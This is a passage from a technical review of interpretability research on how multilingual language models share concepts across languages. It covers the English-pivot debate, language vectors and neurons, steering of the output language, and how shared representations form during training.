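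Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, trained sparse autoencoders on layer 16, the middle layer, of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. Over 90% of Llama-3's training text was English, while Aya was designed for 23 languages. For grammatical properties such as number, gender and tense, the researchers trained a linear probe in each language and estimated how much each autoencoder feature contributed to the probe's answer. They then took the 32 most influential features per language and measured overlap as the number of shared features divided by the total number of distinct features. The overlap reached 50% for some properties, which for two languages would mean sharing about 21 of 32 features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. For comparison, the features for different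 grammatical values, such as masculine and singular, overlapped by 13.9% on average.

When Brinkmann and colleagues ablated every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the Llama-3 probes' average performance fell to 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64%, so that quarter accounted for most of the drop.

These ablations show what a probe relies on, which may differ from what the model uses. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore also changed single features while Llama-3 translated between English, French, German and Turkish. Raising or lowering one feature often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected its other properties. But for some concepts, changing one feature was often not enough. The strength of the change also had to be tuned for each concept and language, and some outputs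 broke down altogether. A few features that strongly influenced a probe had little effect on the model's output.

The sparse autoencoders may exaggerate the sharing. Brinkmann and colleagues trained them on mostly English text, and although they reconstructed other languages well, the training data gave them few examples from which to learn features found only in, say, Turkish. Turkish text might then activate features learned from English because nothing closer is available. Using a different method, Zhang, Yu and colleagues traced the internal circuits for two grammatical tasks in English and Chinese, and found evidence that models use the same circuit where both languages follow the same grammatical process.

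### An antonym circuit in three languages

A circuit is a set of features and the connections through which they affect one another and the output. Researchers traced one in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In each language, one group of features represented smallness and another represented the request for an antonym. Together they activated features for largeness. In parallel, features that responded to signs of the prompt's language, such as an opening quotation mark in French text, led the model to express largeness in that language.

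Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 were influential enough to remain in the simplified circuits for all three. The circuits therefore shared an overall structure and many components, but not all of their features were the same.

The researchers then replaced one part at a time. When they replaced the antonym features with synonym features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in each prompt's language. When they replaced the smallness features with heat features, also from English, it gave the opposite of "hot" in all three languages. Replacing the features that track the prompt's language changed only the language of the answer. The synonym features had to be about four times as strong as in normal use before the model gave synonyms, which suggests that they capture only part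 of the mechanism. The strength needed was similar in the three languages. Still, components found in English performed the same role in French and Chinese, which similarity between activations alone would not establish.

A broader comparison measured the proportion of features active in both a paragraph and its translation. This proportion was highest in the middle layers and much lower near the input and output, as the three-stage account predicts.

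### English or language-neutral?

Researchers disagree about what kind of concept space languages share in the middle layers. One view, the English-pivot reading, is that a model represents a French sentence roughly as it would the English translation. Another is that the representation is language-neutral, belonging to no particular language. Schut, Gal and Farquhar gave evidence in 2025 that models favor English representations. Wendler and colleagues take the intermediate view that the concepts are language-neutral but lie closest to English.

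Much of the evidence is consistent with the model working in English, but also with it working in neutral concepts that happen to lie near English vocabulary vectors, as in the FLOWER example. Either would make English words appear in the logit lens and give translations similar activations. Either would also explain why features found in English can steer French and Chinese output. Averaging across languages does not distinguish the two, because if a model turned German, Dutch and Russian words into the same English representation, their average would still be that English representation.

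Models trained mainly on other languages provide a better test. Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to Baichuan-2, whose main training language is Chinese. When it processed English text, its middle layers were closer to Chinese tokens and only its final layers moved towards English. The language that appears in the middle layers therefore depends on the training data, not on any special status of English. In BLOOM, which has a more balanced training mixture, no language clearly dominated the middle layers, and the closest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning. Translated sentences still had similar activations there, so a model can evidently represent different languages similarly without a pivot language that the lens can identify.

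*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested the role of training data by training models on different proportions of English. Shared representations formed even when neither English nor any other language dominated the data. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of Baichuan-2 with BLOOM, since those models also differ in tokenizer, data and design. However, a model that does have a dominant language may still rely on it.

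Brinkmann and colleagues found similar overlap between languages' grammatical features in Llama-3, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya, which was trained on a deliberately multilingual mixture. If the overlap came from routing everything through English, it should be greater in Llama-3. However, the autoencoders used to find the features in both models were trained on the same mostly English text, which could have hidden a difference.

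Körner and colleagues came close to testing the two readings against each other. Besides the multilingual average, they tried activations copied from a task in which EuroLLM repeated an English word. If the model's shared space were English, these activations should have worked best for every output language. When the output was English, they did work best at first, although the multilingual average was not far behind. When the output was Chinese or Russian, they did no better than the average and sometimes did worse. This result favours the neutral reading, but the comparison is uneven. The English activation came from one source prompt, while the average came from dozens, which reduces noise. English also made up a smaller share of EuroLLM's training data than of Llama-2's, at 50% for most of training and 32.5% in the final phase.

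Other evidence suggests that English has an advantage even where languages share a representation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's antonym circuit, the features for largeness often influenced the English output words more strongly and directly than the French or Chinese ones, which depended more on additional language-specific features. English behaved like a default that the model had to override. Wong, Siddique and Sajjad (2026), in *LangFIR*, report a related asymmetry in Llama 3.1 8B. They searched for features specific to each language and ablated the strongest two. For Portuguese and German, this made the model noticeably worse at predicting text in that language, but for English it had almost no effect. They suggest that information about English is mixed into general concepts and spread over many features. Their method may also contribute, since it discards features that respond to random sequences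 of tokens. Many tokens in the model's vocabulary are English words or word fragments, so this filter could have removed English features in particular.

The evidence best fits concepts that languages share but that lie closer to the dominant training language and are easier to express in it. There is little evidence that models literally translate their input into English words and then work on those. A more decisive test would use distinctions that English does not make. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue. If a model converted Russian input into English words, the difference would tend to disappear in the middle layers, and the late layers could not recover it. Finding the difference in the middle layers, and showing that the late layers use it, would rule out a purely English representation even if the closest vocabulary token were "blue".

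### From words and grammar to truth

A model could share a representation of what a sentence says across languages without sharing a representation of whether it is true. The direct evidence so far concerns nouns, antonyms and grammatical categories, which a model can largely recognise from the words in the prompt. To judge whether "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, it has to combine the parts of the sentence, retrieve a fact and compare the two. It could use the same concepts for CHICAGO and CANADA in every language and still represent the result of that comparison along a different direction in each.

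Similarity between whole activations cannot show whether two languages share a direction for a particular concept, and neither can the similar overall spread of languages in XLM-R. Suppose an English claim and its Arabic translation share a component of length 10 for topic and content, and each also has a truth component of length 1 perpendicular to the shared one. If the two truth components are also perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the full activations is 100/101, or about 0.99. An English truth probe would then be useless in Arabic, even though the two sentences would look almost identical in the middle layers.

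The order of the stages also depends on the task. In the translation experiments of Dumas and colleagues, the output language entered before the concept. They note that Fierro and colleagues found the reverse order when studying how multilingual models recall facts. A layer that works well for comparing noun concepts may therefore be the wrong one for comparing truth. Brinkmann and colleagues also point out that sparse autoencoders find only features that a model encodes linearly, and more abstract concepts may not be encoded that way.

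A model's knowledge can differ between languages. *Bridging the Language Gap* (Sun, Huang and colleagues) describes models that correctly answer an English question requiring several linked facts but fail on the same question in another language. The models might lack the facts in that language, or have them but fail to retrieve them. In either case, as with the agreement probes in Hindi and Turkish, an English truth probe could fail in the other language even if the two languages share a truth direction.

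## Where language-specific parts appear in the network

A multilingual model that shares concepts between languages still has to track which language it is reading and which one to write in. Researchers have looked for this information at every depth of the network, in whole activations and in single neurons.

### How the layers differ

Linear probes can identify a text's language well before the output. In *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a comparison of steering methods in 32 languages, probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were over 99% accurate from layer 14 of 32 onwards. Yet languages also overlap most in the middle layers. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama 2's activations for factual questions in English and 11 other languages. The average cosine similarity peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers and fell near the output.

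These findings are compatible because a probe needs only a small, consistent difference. Suppose the activations for an English sentence and its Thai translation share a content component of length 10, and a perpendicular language component is +1 for English and −1 for Thai. Their cosine similarity is (100 − 1)/(100 + 1) = 0.98, but a probe can still identify the language every time from the sign of the language component. If later layers enlarge that component to 6, the cosine similarity falls to 64/136 = 0.47, while the probe's accuracy stays at 100%. Probe accuracy therefore shows whether language information is present, and cosine similarity shows how much of the activation it takes up.

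By that second measure, language matters most in the late layers. In *CLaS-Bench*, the languages' vectors were least alike in layers 22 to 32. Wong and colleagues found that language-specific features were more strongly active there, and that ablating them generally did more damage.

The evidence for the early layers is less consistent. *CLaS-Bench* found that language vectors became steadily less similar from the first layers to the last, and took this as a sign that early layers are language-neutral. But Wong and colleagues found the most language-specific features in the earliest and latest layers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because averages over a whole language can be similar even when individual sentences activate different features.

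Tokenization also affects how similar activations are across languages in the early layers. Wang and colleagues measured activations at the end of prompts that closed with "The answer is:". Llama 2 usually treated the colon as a separate token, identical in most languages, so similarity was high from the first layers except in Chinese and Japanese, which use different colon characters. BLOOM often merged the colon with the preceding word, and its similarity in the early layers was lower.

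### Language vectors and sparse dimensions

Kirtane and Huang computed a language vector for each of 19 languages, defined as the difference between that language's mean activation and the English mean. They tested three models on two mathematics datasets and one dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. Adding the vectors to prompts with English examples improved average accuracy in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did about as well with the vectors as when it first translated the examples itself, but translating took an average of 324 extra tokens per question.

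The vectors also worked outside the task that produced them. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, vectors from the sentence dataset raised mathematics accuracy from 73.6% to 77.0%, slightly above the 76.5% reached with vectors from the mathematics data.

Related languages had similar vectors. The cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, was 0.024 between Hindi and Urdu and 0.027 between Catalan and Galician. Hindi and Urdu use different scripts, so a shared script can't explain their closeness. Some similarity is built in because every vector subtracts the same English mean. Even if the English mean and two other languages' means were perpendicular and equally long, the two languages' vectors would have a cosine of 0.5. Another cluster contained Arabic, Thai, Swahili and Vietnamese, which belong to four language families.

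*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* switches a model's output language by overwriting 400 coordinates, which it can find without any English text or translations. The method averages the model's activations over about 50 sentences in the target language, at a middle layer and at the last layer, and selects the coordinates that change most between the two layers. In Llama2-7B, 44.6% of the 400 coordinates selected this way were also selected using English and target-language averages at the last layer. For the top 50 coordinates, the overlap was 77.6%.

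Overwriting the same coordinates with a suitable strength switched the language more than 60% of the time at most intermediate layers, though later layers needed larger values because activations grow with depth. But some of the selected coordinates may not be about language. Even French and Chinese shared 105 of their 400 coordinates, and French and Japanese shared 88, well above chance. The final layers may change some of these coordinates regardless of the language.

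### Language neurons

Language vectors and sparse dimensions describe the residual stream, so they don't show which part of a layer wrote the information there. Earlier work examined neurons, the individual units inside a layer's feed-forward part. In 2024, Tang and colleagues introduced a method called LAPE, short for language activation probability entropy. It records how often a neuron is active on text in each language, scales these frequencies so that they add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

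H = −Σ p_L log p_L

A neuron that is equally active in four languages has an entropy of 1.39. If one language accounts for 97% of its activity and the other three for 1% each, the entropy is 0.17. LAPE selects neurons with low entropy, and the experimenter switches them on or off to change the output language. Kojima and colleagues, also in 2024, instead ranked neurons by how well their average activation in a sentence predicted the target language, then replaced the activations of the selected neurons.

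*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* compared both methods with its own on a prompt that asked for a translation but didn't name the target language. In Llama2-7B, overwriting sparse dimensions produced the intended language in over 90% of cases, compared with 72% for LAPE and 61% for Kojima and colleagues' method. But LAPE's successful translations were closer to the reference translations, scoring 21.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences, compared with about 18 for the sparse dimensions. Each method's BLEU score covers only its own successes, so some of this gap may come from differences in which sentences succeeded.

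*CLaS-Bench* found that the neurons LAPE selected overlapped substantially only between languages of the same family. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these neurons were most numerous in layers 24 to 28.

### Language-specific features

Sparse autoencoders are meant to separate the functions that a single neuron mixes together. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, used them to search for features tied to one language in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 100 parallel sentences in ten languages through each model and scored every feature s for every language L:

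ν = (mean strength of s in L) − (average of its mean strengths in the other languages)

One feature in layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B had a mean strength of 16.5 in Chinese, 4.7 in Japanese, 2.5 in Korean and zero in English. Its score for Chinese was about 15.4. For most languages, the top-ranked feature scored far above the rest.

These features respond to context as well as to individual words. When Deng and colleagues ended a Spanish sentence with a French or Korean noun, the Spanish feature became more active on that noun and the feature for the noun's own language became less active. Both changes were larger in deeper layers, and larger for French nouns than for Korean ones.

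To test whether the model uses the features, they ablated the top two for each language and measured the cross-entropy loss, which rises when a model predicts text less well. The loss rose much more for the target language than for the others. Ablating French features barely changed the loss for Japanese but noticeably raised it for Spanish in some layers. In six layers, the second-ranked French feature was also among the top two for Spanish. Ablating both French features together could raise the loss for French by more than the sum of their separate effects, so testing features one at a time can underestimate their importance.

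Wong and colleagues found very few language-specific features in Llama 3.1 8B. For each language, typically fewer than five of the features active in all 100 sentences passed their random-token filter. So most of the features that were consistently active in Polish text, for example, were responding to something other than Polish.

### Forcing the output language

*CLaS-Bench* tested these approaches on a common task. It translated 70 open-ended English questions into 31 other languages, and native speakers corrected the translations. The model received a question in one language and had to answer in another. The two measures were the share of answers in the intended language and their relevance, which a second language model judged regardless of language. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, so a method must do well on both to score well.

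| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Layer | Aya-Expanse-8B | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 84.5 | 20 | 83.1 | 4 |
| Language neurons (LAPE) | 80.1 | several | 84.2 | several |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | – | 90.2 | – |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 | – | 88.9 | – |
| Linear probe | 48.6 | 20 | 15.0 | 4 |
| Difference in means of sparse-autoencoder features | 42.3 | 25 | not tested | – |
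| Linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 | 16 | 11.1 | 12 |
| Principal component analysis | 15.1 | 4 | 7.1 | 12 |

Difference in means was consistently the best method only in Llama, although the paper's abstract makes the claim without that limit. In Aya, a model built for many languages, an instruction to respond in the target language worked better than any intervention. Llama often failed to follow such instructions. When told in English to respond in English, it did so only 3.7% of the time, compared with 89.1% for Aya. Even in Llama, steering worked less well than an instruction for several languages with less training text. For Swahili, difference in means scored 49.8 and an instruction in English scored 83.8.

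Linear probes scored low even though they identified languages almost perfectly. The paper suggests that they overfit. Another possible reason is that the vector that classifies best need not lie along the change from one language to another, as in Marks and Tegmark's example. Linear discriminant analysis also adjusts its directions to classify better. Principal component analysis finds the directions along which text in one language varies most, and these need not distinguish it from other languages. The comparison was also uneven, because difference in means and LAPE used 10 million tokens per language, while linear discriminant analysis used only 100,000.

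Sparse-autoencoder features did better in a study that chose them individually. Zwirner, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of SAE-based Language Steering on LLM Performance*, steered three models with the best-performing single feature for each of five languages. When the translation prompt didn't name a target language, steering produced the intended one 92% of the time on average. Naming the language in the prompt produced it slightly more often and gave much better text. For English to French in Llama 3.1 8B, BLEU was 44.0 with an instruction and 22.6 with steering. The steered translations were largely correct, but the model tended to add meaningless text after them.

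Combining an instruction with steering helped most with question answering. Zwirner and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B an English passage and question and tried to get it to answer in German, Spanish or Chinese. The model used the right language in 20% to 36% of cases with an instruction alone, and in 84% to 96% when they added steering.

### Choosing a layer

The best layer depends partly on the strength of the intervention. For difference-in-means steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *CLaS-Bench* found that a strength of 1 was enough in the early layers, while a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20. Strong steering in early layers made the text incoherent, presumably because the altered activation affected every later layer.

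*Multilingual Steering by Design* proposes a way to choose the layer before any steering takes place. At each layer, the method computes a vector for each language, as the mean for that language minus the mean for all the others, and correlates every pair of vectors. The eigenvalues λ of the resulting correlation matrix show how far the vectors vary together:

f = λ_max / Σ λ

The first measure, f, is the share of variation along the strongest common direction, and 1 − f is the separability of the languages. The method selects layers where both are 0.5, on the reasoning that a layer needs enough shared structure to preserve the content and enough separation to target one language. If every pair of 21 languages had the same correlation ρ, then f would be (1 + 20ρ)/21, which equals 0.5 when ρ = 0.475.

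The rule selected layers 13 to 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and layers 14 and 23 in Gemma-2-9B. When the prompt and the intended output were in different languages, steering at these layers gave the best overall balance between producing the right language and writing good text. When the two languages matched, the best layers were later in Llama and earlier in Gemma. The paper describes the 0.5 threshold as a working definition rather than a proven optimum.

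*Multilingual Steering by Design* also trained sparse autoencoders on equal amounts of either English text or text in 21 languages. The multilingual autoencoders steered Gemma better on every reported measure, but the gains in Llama were smaller and less uniform. Llama Scope, an existing set of autoencoders for Llama, showed little separation between languages at any layer and had almost no steering effect. Yet Zwirner and colleagues reached 74% to 99% accuracy on translation with the same set. They steered with individually selected features, while *Multilingual Steering by Design* used differences across all features. Its steering also had to override a prompt written in another language. Llama Scope may therefore contain useful language features that are obscured by averaging over all features.

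The depth differs across these studies. Kirtane and Huang's vectors worked best at layers 5 and 10 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where they changed how the model processed examples in the prompt. *CLaS-Bench* used layer 20 of the same model to change the language of its answers. A layer where steering works well is thus not necessarily where the model itself determines the language.

### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

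If late layers convert a shared representation into the output language, they can also introduce errors. Wang and colleagues looked for such errors in Llama 2 7B and BLOOM-560M, using 2,619 facts about 20 relations, such as a country's capital. They compared a question in one language with three kinds of question in another: its translation, a question about the same relation with a different answer, and a question about a different relation.

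In Llama 2, activations for questions about different relations began to diverge around layer 9, as the model processed what the question was about. Activations for questions about the same relation with different answers diverged from layer 12, as the model retrieved the answer. Activations for translations of the same question stayed similar until layer 28 of 32. At that point, the logit lens also showed the English answer falling in rank while the target-language answer kept rising.

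The same analysis covered questions that the model answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. On average, the correct answer still rose in the middle layers, and the wrong one overtook it only near the end. For example, when Llama 2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, the English word "Ottawa" appeared in its middle layers, but it answered "Toronto" in Chinese.

To bypass the late layers, Wang and colleagues fitted a linear map for each language from a late layer n to the final layer N:

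h_N ≈ W h_n + b

They fitted it on 25 correctly answered questions per relation. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. The test included the questions used for fitting, but the model had already answered those correctly, so they can't account for the gain. Translating each question into English and the answer back reduced accuracy to 53.9% in Llama 2 and 28.0% in BLOOM.

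On net, the linear map corrected about 16% of Llama 2's errors and 15% of BLOOM's. The remaining errors may include conversions that a linear map can't repair and facts that the model never retrieved. In Llama 2 the map also started from layer 30, after the conversion had begun, so it replaced only the last part of it. For concept directions, the results still imply that a middle-layer probe can work in a language in which the model's own answers are wrong.

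### Does removing language leave concepts intact?

Under the additive model, adding a language vector leaves concept directions at that layer unchanged, while ablating a language direction can shorten them. Overwriting coordinates also erases the concept's contribution to them. If a concept direction were spread evenly over 4,096 coordinates, overwriting 400 would leave √(1 − 400/4,096), or 95%, of its length. The loss would be much greater if the direction lay mainly in those 400.

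Studies of generated text suggest that changing a model's output language preserves most of the content. In *CLaS-Bench*, Llama's answers averaged 85.5% relevance with difference-in-means steering and about 89% with instructions. But strong interventions can distort the meaning. In one example from *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*, Llama2-7B translated "chain store" into Chinese correctly at a moderate intervention strength but used an overly literal word for "chain" at a higher strength.

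Cross-entropy loss doesn't show whether removing language features also removes meaning. When Deng and colleagues ablated French features, the model may have lost only the ability to predict French words, or it may have lost the meaning of French sentences too. The small effect on Japanese doesn't settle this, because it concerns a different language. In Xie and colleagues' sentiment results, removing more language directions helped less, which gives some reason for caution. English may be especially hard to separate, since Wong and colleagues suggest that information about it is mixed into general concepts.

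A direct test would estimate the direction for truth or refusal in each language before and after removing the language directions, then compare the change with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. It would also have to check whether the model still used the concept, because even an unchanged direction could lose its effect if later layers relied on language information to turn it into an answer.

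## How shared representations form in training and with scale

A multilingual model learns mostly by predicting missing or upcoming words in text written in one language at a time. Its training data rarely places a French sentence next to its Chinese translation, and nothing in the task directly rewards the model for giving the two similar activations. Researchers have proposed several reasons why the activations become similar anyway. Some tokens occur in many languages, all languages pass through the same parameters, and languages resemble one another in structure. A model with limited capacity might also save space by storing each concept once. The training data may contain stray translations and passages that mix languages.

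### Shared tokens

Names, numbers and terms such as "DNA" look the same in many languages. An early hypothesis was that these tokens link the languages and draw other words into the same space. *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?* (2019) compared mBERT with a BERT model trained only on English. The researchers fine-tuned each model to recognise names in one language and tested it in another. The English-only model's success depended on how many word fragments the names in the two languages shared, and it was near zero between languages with different scripts. The same model did well when fine-tuned and tested in one language, so its vocabulary was not the obstacle. Matching tokens can therefore let a skill transfer between languages that share a script, but they can't by themselves explain transfer from English to Chinese.

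*Cross-Lingual Ability of Multilingual BERT* (2019) removed the overlap altogether by shifting the code of every character in English Wikipedia by a large constant. The resulting "Fake-English" kept the grammar and content of English but shared no characters with any other language's text. A bilingual model trained on Fake-English and another language transferred almost as well as one trained on ordinary English and the same language.

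Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019), in *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, tested several causes in one experimental setup. They trained eight-layer encoders on English and one other language (French, Russian or Chinese), then fine-tuned them on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows their accuracy in the other language. Guessing would score about 33%.

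| Training condition | French | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 73.6 | 68.7 | 68.3 |
| No shared tokens | 72.1 | 67.5 | 67.7 |
| Separate layers 1–3 | 72.4 | 65.0 | 63.1 |
| Separate layers 1–6 | 61.9 | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| Separate embeddings and layers 1–6 | 51.6 | 35.8 | 34.4 |

Removing shared tokens lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, while adding more of them helped, especially for distant languages. Replacing some words in the training text with dictionary translations raised accuracy in Chinese to 72.1%.

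### Shared parameters and similar structure

Separating the layers reduced transfer far more than separating the vocabularies. When six of the eight layers and the embeddings were separate, transfer to Russian and Chinese was close to guessing. Fine-tuning may account for part of this drop, because the experimenters froze the language-specific layers at that stage and adjusted only the top two. Still, the result suggests that languages must share parameters for a classifier trained in one to work in another.

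Sharing parameters does not explain why the languages' representations are compatible in the first place. Wu, Conneau and colleagues found that BERT models trained separately on different languages also had similar representations, which a rotation could align. Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, extended this to models that generate text. Their main experiments used Goldfish, a family of small models that each learned a single language, and covered nine languages. If the rows of X and Y hold two models' activations for the same sentences in their respective languages, the best rotation W (which may include a reflection) is the one that minimises

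‖XW − Y‖² subject to WᵀW = I

Zhou and colleagues fitted the rotation on about 4,000 parallel sentences and then searched for the translations of other sentences. The most similar activation belonged to the correct translation 88.7% of the time with the rotation and 0.2% of the time without it. A linear map that could also stretch and shift the activations reached 81.4%, and a small neural network reached 80.9%. The arrangement of sentences was therefore much the same in the separately trained models, but its orientation differed.

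The rotation also transferred facts between models. In a German prompt about one country's capital, the experimenters replaced the German model's activations for the country with the English model's rotated activations for a different country. This made the second country's capital more probable in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model itself. Random activations did so about half the time, and unrotated English ones less often. Across five target languages, the rate with the rotation ranged from 66% to 85%. The paper describes this as flipping the prediction, but its measure counts any rise in the capital's probability, even if the model would still give a different answer.

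Common structure therefore seems to give languages compatible representations, and shared parameters allow a single model to line them up. Word order matters for this alignment. *When is BERT Multilingual?* (2021) changed a language's script completely but kept its word order, and transfer was about as good as training in the new script directly. *Identifying Necessary Elements for BERT's Multilinguality* (2020) reversed the word order of Fake-English, which destroyed almost all sharing even though the model predicted the text nearly as well as before. The paper suggests this happened because BERT uses a separate vector for each absolute position, and the reversal moved corresponding words to different positions. Models that represent relative positions might be less sensitive to word order. Even so, among the Goldfish models, difference in syntax was the strongest predictor of how well two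 languages aligned, with a correlation of −0.64.

### Othello in several languages

Similar structure and shared parameters are not always enough to produce shared representations. Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024) showed this in *mOthello*, using artificial languages for the board game Othello. In the simplest type, each language has its own token for every move, so the same game can be written in any of them. An eight-layer model trained on 20 million games, each written in one randomly chosen language, learned to predict legal moves. To predict them well, it has to track which squares hold black and white pieces, information that no single token contains.

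The experimenters trained a probe to read the board from activations in one language and tested it in another. Probes identified about 97% of squares correctly in their own language, but 53% in a second language that shared no tokens with the first. When one move had the same token in both languages, accuracy across languages rose to 82%, and with two such "anchor" tokens it reached 97%. Four anchors had the same effect when one language split moves into several tokens or wrote them as coordinates. In aligned models, the experimenters could also use a probe from one language to edit the represented board in the other, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

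These results seem to contradict the encoder studies, where shared tokens hardly mattered. Othello's symmetry may be the reason. Rotating every move in a game by 180 degrees around the centre of the board gives another legal game, so without anchors, nothing in the training data shows which corner in one language corresponds to which corner in the other. The model could represent both boards in the same way but in different orientations, and a probe would then read the wrong squares. This would also fit the finding that 20 languages without anchors formed several groups, with good alignment within each group and poor alignment between groups. Natural languages have fewer such ambiguities, because words for different things occur in different contexts.

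Alignment did not guarantee transfer either. Hua and colleagues trained models on games that all began with the same three moves, then fine-tuned them on unrestricted games in one language. With eight anchors the two languages were well aligned, but the models got worse at the other language. Transfer appeared when the model read moves in either language and predicted the next move in a common output vocabulary. One interpretation is that, without a common vocabulary, fine-tuning changed the steps that turn the model's representation of the board into one language's tokens, and the two languages did not share those steps.

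A similar gap appeared in natural languages. In *Alignment without Transfer*, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026) trained 39 models with a billion parameters each on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, alone or in pairs with English. All their tokenizers had 64,000 tokens, but they built them from text in 419, 20, five or two languages, so each study language's share of the vocabulary varied between tokenizers. They measured alignment as the proportion of sentences whose translation was the closest match in both directions. Alignment between English and German first reached 90% at layer 13 with the 419-language tokenizer and at layer 10 with the two-language one.

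To measure transfer, they compared the prediction loss L on a language for a model trained on it alone and one that had seen the same amount of it plus English:

transfer = (L_alone − L_bilingual) / L_alone

With every tokenizer, the average result over the four pairs was between −0.2% and −0.7%, so adding English slightly hurt performance and better alignment made no clear difference. French benefited from English, German was roughly unaffected, and Arabic and Chinese got worse. Each configuration had only one training run. The measure concerns general text prediction, so better alignment could still help a probe or steering vector transfer.

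### Limited capacity and stray translations

The idea that models share concepts across languages to save capacity has little direct support. Wu, Conneau and colleagues proposed it to explain why giving each language its own layers did not improve transfer, but they didn't vary the size of their models. A model trained on Othello moves in two languages can also learn both without aligning them when nothing in training links them, although the small vocabulary of moves may take up little of its capacity.

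Shared representations can form without mixed-language text. The shift that created Fake-English also changed foreign names and quotations in the English articles, so no passage combined Fake-English with the other language. The training data could still have included translations on separate pages, since Wikipedia covers many of the same subjects in different languages. When Wu, Conneau and colleagues trained on Wikipedia for English and general web text for the other language, accuracy on the sentence task fell by only 1.4 points on average, though name recognition fell by 6.2 points. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, each model was trained on its own corpus, and an audit found at most 0.1% English in the non-English corpora.

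Even small amounts of stray text in other languages can affect large models. Körner and colleagues applied their patching test to OLMo-2 7B, whose English training corpus probably contained other languages by accident. Patching in activations averaged over other languages could make the model produce the intended English word, and this worked better as training went on. The researchers suggest that the model gradually encountered more foreign text by chance.

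### Following concepts through training

Most of these experiments examined finished models. Körner and colleagues' main experiment instead followed EuroLLM-1.7B through 26 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. To make the results comparable over time, they ran the same patching test on every checkpoint, using the same 256 pairs of nouns. The two nouns in each pair had no word in common in any of the languages. They inserted the averaged activations from layer 10 onwards, after checking that starting at layers 6 to 14 gave similar curves for translation into English. They then compared the result with the same checkpoint's ordinary translation of the same noun.

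For most language pairs, averages over several languages matched or exceeded ordinary translation throughout training. If the model had first built a separate concept space for each language and merged them later, these averages should have worked badly at early checkpoints. The first checkpoint came after roughly 48 billion tokens, about 1% of the total. A tie that early is weak evidence, because many outputs from the first two checkpoints were gibberish. But the comparison with copied English words, described earlier, also gives no sign of a long period in which only English had a usable concept space.

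Languages differed mainly in how well the model could turn a shared concept into a word. Patching improved translation into English most, into Chinese less and into Russian least. The language of the original word mattered much less with patching than without it, although results for Swahili, which was not in the training data, fluctuated widely. The model translated Cantonese fairly well even though it was not in the data either, probably because Cantonese is similar to Mandarin. With patching, the model mostly got the most frequent English words right early in training, but it almost never produced some of the rare ones.

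Accuracy rose again in the last 10% of training, especially for Polish, Russian, Finnish and Estonian. At that stage the developers added text translated between many languages, whereas earlier translations had mostly been to or from English. Körner and colleagues think the new translations improved alignment. But the developers also cut the share of web text from 77% to 47% and raised the share of high-quality sources, such as books and Wikipedia, from 9% to 34%, so the translations may not account for the whole improvement.

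Besides the changes of word sense described earlier, some other gains over time were artefacts. Early checkpoints tended to copy words instead of translating them. Copying French "coin" ("corner") into English is an error, but copying "balustrade" is acceptable, and the test marked that wrong too because the reference answer was "rail". For "femme", the test accepted "wife" but not "woman". A rising curve can therefore mean that the model has stopped copying or now produces the word on the reference list, with no change in how it represents the concept.

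*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) did find an early language-specific stage in BLOOM. After about 6 billion tokens, the model had a feature that detected main verbs only in English, and its features for conjunctions and relative pronouns were also language-specific. The features that languages already shared mostly detected punctuation. The language-specific features later merged, and by 55 billion tokens the model also had more abstract ones, such as a feature for the concept of a boss in several languages. This is compatible with the EuroLLM results, since a similar merger there could have finished before the first checkpoint. Apertus 8B has the same limitation, because its first public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, when patching already worked about as well as it did at any later checkpoint.

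Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026), in *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, trained a two-layer GPT-2 model first on English and then on German or Finnish. They compared its activations for 20 sentences per language with those of the English-only version. For English sentences, the cosine similarity between the two versions was 0.76 to 0.87 in the two layers but below zero at the embeddings. German and Finnish activations in the layers moved closer to those of the English-only model during the second stage. That might mean the new language was using existing English structure, but activations could also have become more alike in general, and the study had no control for this. It compared each sentence only with itself at an earlier stage, so it didn't measure sharing between languages. The English stage also lasted only 70 training steps, and each condition was run once.

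### Size, data and language mix

Limited capacity may force languages to share representations, in which case smaller models should share more. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis instead proposes that models converge on similar representations as they get better at describing the world, which implies that larger models should share more. Comparing finished models rarely shows which explanation is right, because larger models usually have more training data and often a different mixture of languages.

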